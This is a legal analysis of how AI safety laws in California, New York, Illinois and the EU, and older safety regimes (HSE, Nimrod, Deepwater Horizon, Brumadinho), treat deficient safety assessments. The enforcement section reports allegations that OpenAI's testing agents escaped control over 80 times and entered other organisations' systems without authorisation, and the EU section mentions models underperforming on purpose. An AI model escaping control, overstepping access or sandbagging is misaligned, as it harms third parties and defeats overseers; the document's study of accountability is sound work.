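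A large developer faces a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that complies with the act
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

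The act does not mention state of mind for a missing document or a departure from the framework. A developer breaks the law whether its staff forgot a promised test or its managers cancelled it to save time. The reason might still affect the size of the penalty if a court treats it as part of the violation's severity.

A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not make one about its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces in good faith that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but relies on a test that nobody had checked. If a reasonable developer would have checked the test, the statement is not exempt.

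This is close to a negligence standard, and it lets a court examine the quality of an evaluation. But it applies only if the developer has made a false or misleading claim about a catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model evading control, an unsupervised model committing a cyberattack or serious crime, or expert help with a weapon of mass destruction.

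The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the duty to follow a framework is only as demanding as the framework itself. For example, a developer must describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risk, but it doesn't have to use them. It can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

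This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises that two outside teams will test every new model for biological risks, while another promises to seek outside testing "where appropriate". Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. The first company has broken the law and the second probably has not, even though the public faces the same danger from both. An attorney general could argue that a very vague framework is not a "compliant document", but that argument would work only against the vaguest ones.

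The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the act requires it. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

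*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, makes a serious argument for this restraint. AI changes so quickly that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. But the state receives mostly summaries under SB 53 and has no general right to inspect the tests behind them.

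Employees may supply some of the missing evidence. The act protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. In a retaliation claim, the employee must show on the balance of probabilities that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. In a claim for penalties, the burden of proof does not shift to the company.

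### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that these changes brought the bill closer to California's act. They included the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The changes also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

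A more important change is that the final text, which follows California's approach, appears to have dropped a ban on deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill that the legislature first passed included the ban, and AGORA's summary of that version, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, lists it among the main provisions. A court applying the ban would have had to decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

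New York still goes further than California in some respects. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement of the original signing, says developers must describe their safety plans in detail and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting duty arises once a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, which makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by keeping its investigation open.

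The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that this office can make rules. Those rules could specify what a "detailed" account of an evaluation has to contain, such as how much elicitation the testers did. A developer that published a vague account would then have left out a required disclosure, which is far easier to prove than a bad test. The office probably could not require a given level of safety, because its rules have to stay within the powers that the act grants.

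The New York Law Journal (2025) explained shortly after the signing that New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report as required or make false statements. It called the penalties "modest". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that both states' laws could be prime targets under President Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

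### Audits in Illinois and independent verifiers in California

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to these laws, but it adds independent audits from 2028. Their effect will depend on what the auditors have to decide. Comparing a company's records with its framework can uncover departures that no outsider would otherwise notice, but auditors would be judging adequacy only if they had to say whether the tests were strong enough.

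Earlier American proposals would have given auditors the narrower task of checking compliance. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030 to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have had to identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. That requirement is useful even in a compliance audit, because it records vagueness as a defect.

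Two other Californian measures concern those who assess AI systems. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems with the state's approval. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest, including one that stops them from moving straight into a job with a company they have just audited.

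Neither measure is meant to punish developers for weak safety cases. AB 1405 regulates auditors, but it could indirectly affect a developer's liability, since a court will give more weight to an audit by a qualified, independent auditor.

Under an early version of SB 813, if a verifier had certified a developer's system and someone sued the developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Without such a clause, a certificate is only evidence of care, and a claimant can challenge it by showing that the verifier saw only favourable results.

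### The EU AI Act

Among providers of general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure.

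These duties concern quality, so a provider that ran a crude test has not evaluated its model in line with the state of the art, even if it followed its own plan exactly and described the test honestly.

Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the relevant rules. The Commission can also fine a provider that fails to supply a document or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can do the same if a provider refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, or ignores a request to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

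Ordinary negligence is therefore enough, whereas the ship pollution directive in *Intertanko* required serious negligence. The Court of Justice interpreted the same pair of words in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case on data protection fines. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law. The authority does not have to show that management knew. If the court carries this over to AI, a developer could be fined even if the engineer who knew that a test was broken never told the chief executive.

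The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out the duties in more detail. It is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. A provider that does not follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This resembles a safety case in that the provider starts with the burden of showing it, but the Commission would still have to establish an infringement before imposing a fine.

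The code's Safety and Security chapter comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a safety case. For each model, a signatory must give the Commission a report that explains in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could realistically achieve, and they must guard against the model underperforming on purpose. If the justification is materially undermined after release, the signatory must update the report.

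The Commission's power to fine these providers began only in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. "State of the art" is also a hard standard to apply when the best tests in the field may be poor. A developer could argue that its evaluation was as good as any competitor's. The Commission would then have to decide whether the phrase means what leading companies do or what the best available science would allow.

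### Which deficiencies do the laws punish?

The table shows how three of the laws treat the five kinds of deficiency. Illinois's entries would probably be close to California's, except that a missing audit would also be a breach from 2028.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing** | Yes: framework, release report or incident report | Yes, on the same model | Yes: evaluation, risk assessment or incident report |
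| **Not followed** | Yes | Yes, on the same model | Indirectly: a departure is evidence that the provider broke its duties |
| **Inadequate** | Rarely: if the document is too thin to comply, or the developer made an unreasonable claim | Rarely, though the new office's rules could demand more detail | Yes |
| **Outdated** | Partly: yearly review of the framework, new report for a substantially modified model | Partly, on the same model | Yes, because the duty to assess risks continues |
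| **Misleading** | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Yes | Yes, for information given to the Commission |
| **Fault required** | None stated, apart from the exception for false statements | Similar to California | Intention or negligence |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| **Maximum** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

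The American laws punish the deficiencies that are easiest to prove, which courts can establish without deciding how much testing is enough. They are weakest against a developer that adopts an undemanding plan, follows it carefully and describes it truthfully.

The AI laws in force can still punish inadequacy when a company writes a standard of quality into its own framework. If the company promises to test with the best available elicitation, for example, a weak test departs from the framework. But a lawyer advising the company would see this risk and recommend softer wording. Public pressure, or rules that require more detail, would have to counter that advice.

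There is a similar gap when a safety case becomes outdated. Suppose that a week after a release, someone publishes a simple prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. SB 53 requires a new report when the developer deploys a substantially modified model, but here the model has not changed. Unless the developer committed to a new assessment in its framework, it may have no duty under the act to make one. A signatory to the European code would have to revisit its justification.

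The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $600 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million. A prosecutor could allege many violations, but the Californian penalty still looks small beside the commercial value of an earlier release. For a company that large, the main effect of the penalty is probably a public finding that it broke its own safety rules, which claimants could use in a negligence suit. SB 53 states that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law, so such suits remain possible.

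### Enforcement so far

Apparently, no one had been penalized under any of these laws by mid-November 2026. The most important case relies on much older law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) while investigating the Hugging Face attack. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

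The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal bases on its first page: the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public bodies to end a public nuisance. That page does not mention SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The California Attorney General's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators deliberately gave it "broad, sweeping language". Its three words reach different deficiencies:

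- **Fraudulent** covers misleading statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies.
- **Unlawful** lets the state rely on a breach of some other law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. In principle, a breach of SB 53 could also be used in this way.
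- **Unfair** can cover conduct that breaks no specific rule. One test that courts use weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, which could lead them to judge whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

The nuisance claim raises the question of adequacy more directly. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that the whole community, or a considerable number of people, has a right to enjoy. In its complaint, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable" environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

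The state will probably rely on what OpenAI knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's lawyers allege that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the company only missed them, the claim that it knew is weaker, although the state also alleges that OpenAI already knew its models behaved unpredictably.

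The choice of older law makes sense because SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. The state also wants the company's profits from the alleged misconduct. Since SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk, it might not cover an attack that fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The state wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. Misleading statements can add up to far more violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

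OpenAI disputes the state's account. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson said that the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company had previously called the attack a "warning shot", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

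Other states have also turned to general law. The Associated Press reported that at least eight were already suing OpenAI when California filed its case, mostly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and vulnerable adults. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, for example, relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. These suits concern what a released product did to its users, so a developer's evaluations are at issue only indirectly. Alabama has also subpoenaed OpenAI, but a subpoena obtains evidence and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

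A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency's main statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices, so the agency could also act against misleading safety claims without an AI law. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of that ban. It usually obtains an order first, then seeks penalties if the company violates it.

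The European Commission has so far asked developers for information, which is an early step. But under Article 101, if a developer negligently answers a formal request with an incomplete account of its tests, the Commission can fine it without having to show that the tests were bad.

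## How have older hazardous industries treated deficient safety assessments?

British safety regulators have graded poor safety work in factories, mines and railways for decades, and their methods are more developed than anything in AI law. Courts in several countries have also dealt with safety assessments that failed before a disaster. A poor assessment has rarely led to a conviction by itself. Prosecutors have usually needed something more, such as a lie, an ignored warning or a statute that punishes a company for exposing people to risk.

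### How inspectors grade a breach

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain. When its inspectors find a breach, they use HSE's seven-step *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to help them choose a response. They first identify the most important problems. If anyone is at risk of serious injury, inspectors can stop the work immediately.

In the third step, which is the core of the method, the inspector estimates the actual risk the company is creating and the benchmark risk, which is the risk that would remain if the company did everything the law requires. HSE calls the difference the risk gap and grades it as nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme. In one of its examples, a lathe with an unguarded spinning bar, the gap is extreme because someone will probably be seriously hurt and a guard would eliminate that risk.

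Inspectors normally choose from a few descriptions of how bad an injury could be and how likely it is, rather than calculating probabilities. They use a separate grid for dangers that could hurt many people at once. At this stage they consider the harm that could credibly have happened, so a near miss can produce the same gap as a fatal accident.

The inspector then considers how clear the standard was. A defined standard appears in legislation or an approved code of practice. An established standard comes from other published codes or well-known industry practice. An interpretative standard is one that specialists or the inspector worked out from general principles. The table shows the response that HSE expects in each case. An improvement notice orders a company to correct a breach by a deadline.

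| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

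In the remaining steps, the inspector can make the response harsher or milder, usually by one level. Past incidents, earlier warnings, serious injuries and deliberate cost-cutting all count against the company. The inspector also has to consider the public interest. HSE's web page *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* describes the model as a guide, not a strict set of rules. HSE's *Enforcement decision*, a set of answers for its staff, says that HSE treats the completed forms as legally privileged, so outsiders rarely see the grades.

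Some hazardous industries need permission to operate from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and companies in them may have to submit a safety case. But HSE classes most failures to produce a good safety case as administrative. It calls a safety case "absent" if the company never submitted one and "inadequate" if its quality is poor. Under a "defined" standard, either failure leads to an improvement notice. Under a standard that is only "established", an inadequate safety case leads to a letter. HSE does not usually prosecute administrative failures that create no risk themselves, unless the company's record or the public interest calls for it.

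HSE is much more likely to prosecute if a company departs from the terms of its permission and the risk gap is extreme. It also expects to prosecute anyone who wilfully supplies false information about something that creates a significant risk. The American AI laws similarly punish departures and false statements more readily than weak tests.

HSE can reject a weak safety case or stop further work, so a company that cannot make its case may be unable to operate. This gives the company a strong commercial reason to prepare its case properly, even if nobody ever prosecutes it. One large difference under SB 53 is that California's attorney general has no similar power to refuse a release.

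### When is a precaution too expensive to require?

Many duties in British safety law apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual explanation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over a miner's death after the side of an underground road collapsed. The mine's owner had a duty to make the road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case summary, the owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the "money, time or trouble" needed to prevent it, and could leave out a precaution only if that burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

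This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. An extra safety measure that cost £3 million and prevented £1 million of harm would fail that comparison, but an inspector could still require it if the danger was serious enough.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between. It argues in more detailed guidance that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk, and that an accident killing ten people should count for more than ten accidents killing one each. HSE does not accept a company's inability to afford a measure as a reason for omitting it.

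Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, once the prosecution has proved that a company exposed people to a risk, the company must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in *R v Davies* (2002). The rule puts the company in much the same position as a developer presenting a safety case.

Not everyone accepts the test of gross disproportion. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, thought it added an unjustified requirement to the words of the statute. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, discusses this criticism and points out that *Edwards* was a compensation claim decided long before Parliament passed the 1974 Act.

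The disagreement matters more for new technology than for routine work. In routine work, inspectors mostly compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, but for new technology there may be none. HSE then expects the company to follow whatever good practice does apply and to add any further measure that would not be grossly disproportionate.

HSE also warns that even a universal industry practice may not be good enough. But a high standard that a few companies have adopted does not bind the rest until HSE recognises it as good practice. If AI regulators took the same approach, one developer's unusually thorough testing would not automatically become a legal duty for its competitors.

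### How fault affects the fine

A company can break the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 without being grossly at fault and without hurting anyone. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a case about bacteria in a museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

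The degree of fault matters mainly when the judge sets the fine. English judges follow a 2015 Sentencing Council guideline that has four levels of culpability. The fines below are starting points for a company with turnover of at least £50 million, in the most serious category of harm.

| Culpability | Meaning | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Deliberate breach of the law, or flagrant disregard for it | £4 million |
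| High | Fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring warnings from staff | £2.4 million |
| Medium | Fell short by less, or had proper systems that staff did not follow well enough | £1.3 million |
| Low | Minor or isolated failings | £300,000 |

For the top level of health and safety offence, a large company's fine can range from £2.6 million to £10 million, and a judge can go higher if its turnover is far above £50 million, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*. The starting point for the same offence is £250,000 for a business with a turnover below £2 million. Judges assess harm by the risk the company created as well as any injuries.

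The law of corporate manslaughter defines a gross breach in almost the same words as "fell far short". A jury that is unsure whether the company fell that far must acquit it of manslaughter, but in a safety prosecution the same doubt only lowers the fine. Prosecutors can therefore win a safety case without proving how bad the work was, which may explain why these cases are easier to bring.

The Croydon tram crash led to prosecutions over flawed risk assessment. On 9 November 2016, a tram took a sharp bend at three times the permitted speed and overturned, killing seven people. Transport for London, which owned the network, and the company that ran the trams pleaded guilty to offences under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protects people other than employees.

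The trade magazine Rail Engineer reports that the judge considered Transport for London and the tram operator highly culpable because they had no effective assessment of the risk of speeding on bends. They had also failed to consider an earlier incident in which a tram nearly overturned at the same place. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Transport for London was fined £10 million, reduced from £15 million, and the operator was fined £4 million. The prosecution took nearly seven years. A jury separately acquitted the driver of failing to take reasonable care.

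### False safety information about self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has stricter rules than most safety law on what companies tell the regulator. The rules cover businesses that obtain authorisation for self-driving vehicles or run services with them, including those still applying. Under section 24, these businesses commit an offence if they give the government information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or if they fail to provide safety information when required.

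Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The prosecution does not have to show that the company knew the information was wrong, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone who destroys, alters or suppresses such information to keep accurate details from the government also commits an offence.

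Section 25 adds an aggravated offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Suppose a company applies for authorisation and leaves out required test results showing that its cars often fail to detect cyclists in the rain. One of the cars later hits and kills a cyclist in the rain. The prosecution has to prove that the missing results would have led a reasonable person to see a greater risk of that kind of accident, and that such an accident then killed or seriously injured someone.

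The prosecution does not have to prove that officials would have refused the application if they had seen the results. The company must prove that its omission no longer had a significant effect on the risk by the time of the crash. This avoids much of the difficulty over causation that *Broughton* created for manslaughter.

The Act also addresses the difficulty of identifying a responsible person in a large company. Regulations can require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, so does the nominee, unless the nominee proves that they took all reasonable precautions. The nominee can't rely on the company's defence. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

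*Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) explains why ordinary negligence fits self-driving cars badly. Negligence depends on what someone foresaw or controlled, but a system that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its designer nor its user could predict, and many people contribute to it. An offence of misreporting information is easier to apply because the prosecutor can compare the company's report with its records. However, it does not cover a company that ran poor tests and reported them honestly.

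These offences are untested, and the authorisation system they are meant to protect is not yet running. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). In June 2026 the government was still consulting on a draft of the Act's safety principles, according to Lightwood's (2026) ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

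### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct.

The Ministry of Defence and the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), written for the government by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

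BAE Systems presented its work as complete although it had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not told the ministry how much work remained. The ministry's project team then closed the open hazards on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, but its staff supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

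Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He criticised BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and named individuals at all three. His report led to a new regulator for military aviation, but no criminal convictions followed.

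The law made a prosecution difficult. HSE cannot prosecute the Ministry of Defence, because government departments are immune under the 1974 Act and face only formal censure. The offence of corporate manslaughter did not come into force until 2008. The two companies were not immune, but without that offence, a manslaughter case against either would have needed a guilty individual senior enough to represent the company.

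### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig were preparing to leave a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. They ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether its seal holds. If the seal holds, the pressure stays at zero after the crew bleeds it off.

The pressure in the drill pipe repeatedly rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, while a second pipe showed zero. Someone on the rig attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect" from heavy fluid above. The crew and BP's two supervisors on board, Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, accepted the explanation and treated the test as a success. Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven men died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days.

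*Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, reported that neither federal regulations nor written industry protocols had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the negative-pressure test, and that the regulations did not require the test. In a 2014 civil case, Judge Carl Barbier nevertheless found BP grossly negligent, partly because of how its staff had handled the test. Donald Vidrine, a BP supervisor on the rig, had discussed the readings by telephone with an engineer in Houston, and neither man had stopped the work.

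The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled. Barbier found that about 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, so BP's maximum penalty rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled this part of the case for $5.5 billion.

BP had already pleaded guilty to 11 counts under a federal law on deaths at sea, under which ordinary negligence is enough to convict. It admitted that its supervisors had negligently misread the test. It also pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by giving misleading estimates of how fast the oil was leaking. The criminal settlement cost $4 billion.

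The cases against the two supervisors mostly failed. Prosecutors charged both with manslaughter, but the courts dismissed some of the charges because the law on deaths at sea did not cover people in their jobs. The remaining manslaughter charges required proof of more serious fault, and prosecutors dropped them in 2015 because they no longer believed they could meet that standard. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence in 2016.

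Halliburton, which had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well, pleaded guilty to destroying evidence. After the explosion, its staff ran computer simulations of the cement job, and a manager ordered them to delete the results. Prosecutors could prove this without establishing whether the cement job had been good enough.

### The earthquake advisers in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. On 31 March, a national panel on major risks met there to assess the danger. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

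Prosecutors charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. They accused the seven of making a superficial assessment that reassured people who would otherwise have slept outdoors, as many local families traditionally did after a tremor. In a television interview, De Bernardinis had described the tremors as a favourable release of energy and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Prosecutors did not accuse the seven of failing to predict the earthquake, which no one could have done.

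A recorded phone call later showed that the agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. A court acquitted him in a separate trial.

In 2012 a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He linked their conduct to 29 of the deaths, relying on evidence from relatives about why the victims had stayed at home. Scientists around the world objected that experts would stop advising governments if they could go to prison for it.

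An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014, and Italy's highest court confirmed the decision the next year. The appeal judges measured the scientists' work against what seismologists knew at the time, and separated that work from what the public had heard, since De Bernardinis had given his interview before the meeting started. The courts upheld his conviction but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. He had told the public, without any scientific basis, that the tremors made a large earthquake less likely.

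### The certified dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people, including two unborn babies. The mining company Vale owned the dam. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable.

Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor below 1 should fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers reportedly calculated a factor of 1.09 for sudden liquefaction, in which solid waste starts to flow like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers reportedly justified a lower minimum of 1.05, so the dam passed. According to press reports of internal emails, one of the engineers had written months earlier that the dam would not pass and that Vale would pressure the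 firm to sign.

Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged 16 people with homicide in 2020. The case then had to restart because of a dispute over whether state or federal courts should hear it (The Brazilian Report). By January 2026, seven years after the collapse, no one had been held criminally responsible (Agência Brasil, 2026). Hearings began on 23 February against 11 people from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD.

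On 7 April, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reinstated charges against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman. A regional court had dropped the case against him in 2024 because it saw no evidence that he was involved (Agência Brasil, 2026). *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO* reports that prosecutors argue documents show he failed to act on known risks.

The prosecution relies on *dolo eventual*, a level of fault between intention and negligence. Giannini and Kwik explain that it applies to someone who does not know whether their conduct will cause harm but accepts that it might. Someone who sees the same danger but unreasonably assumes that no harm will result is only negligent. Prosecutors therefore have to show both what the defendants knew about the danger and whether they accepted it. The defendants say the collapse was unforeseeable and blame a drilling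 survey for triggering it, according to Particle.news' *Federal Court Opens Hearings in Brumadinho Dam Collapse Case*.

No criminal court has yet ruled on whether certifying the dam was a crime. In Brazil, the evidence hearings are due to continue until May 2027, after which the judge will decide whether to send the case to a jury. In Germany, Munich prosecutors had not decided whether to bring charges when the Brazilian hearings opened, according to the campaign group ECCHR in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*.

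A civil court in Munich is also considering whether TÜV SÜD should pay compensation. About 1,400 claimants are seeking R$3.2 billion (around €600 million), according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm. After hearings in May 2026, the court planned to take technical evidence and hear witnesses.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission finished its case against Vale much sooner. It accused the company in 2022 of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and Vale agreed the next year to pay $55.9 million. The commission did not need to prove why the dam collapsed.

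### Why some failures led to charges and others to criticism

Nimrod and Brumadinho differ most clearly in what the people involved allegedly knew. Haddon-Cave described people who assumed that the aircraft was safe and therefore never checked properly. In Brazil, prosecutors say that the defendants had a calculation showing a thin safety margin and went ahead. BP's supervisors fall between these two cases because they saw an alarming reading but convinced themselves that it was not a problem.

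Even written warnings may not be enough for a conviction. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima nuclear plant. Managers asked for more research but had not built new defences when a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011. Japanese courts acquitted the former executives, finding the earthquake forecast behind the calculation too unreliable to make the disaster foreseeable. The Supreme Court ended the case in 2025. An AI executive who received an alarming but disputed test result could make a similar defence.

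*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the accident. If a company can avoid criminal liability by treating bad news as uncertain, its managers have a reason to leave the uncertainty unresolved. A duty to follow up on warnings within a fixed time would reduce that incentive.

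False statements were easier to punish than poor judgement. BP's misleading estimates and Halliburton's deleted simulations both led to guilty pleas. The only L'Aquila defendant whose conviction survived had made an unfounded public statement. Nimrod is an exception, because no conviction followed even though Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had given its customer a misleading impression. An offence like the one in the Automated Vehicles Act would have made such a case easier to bring, since the company would have had to prove its diligence.

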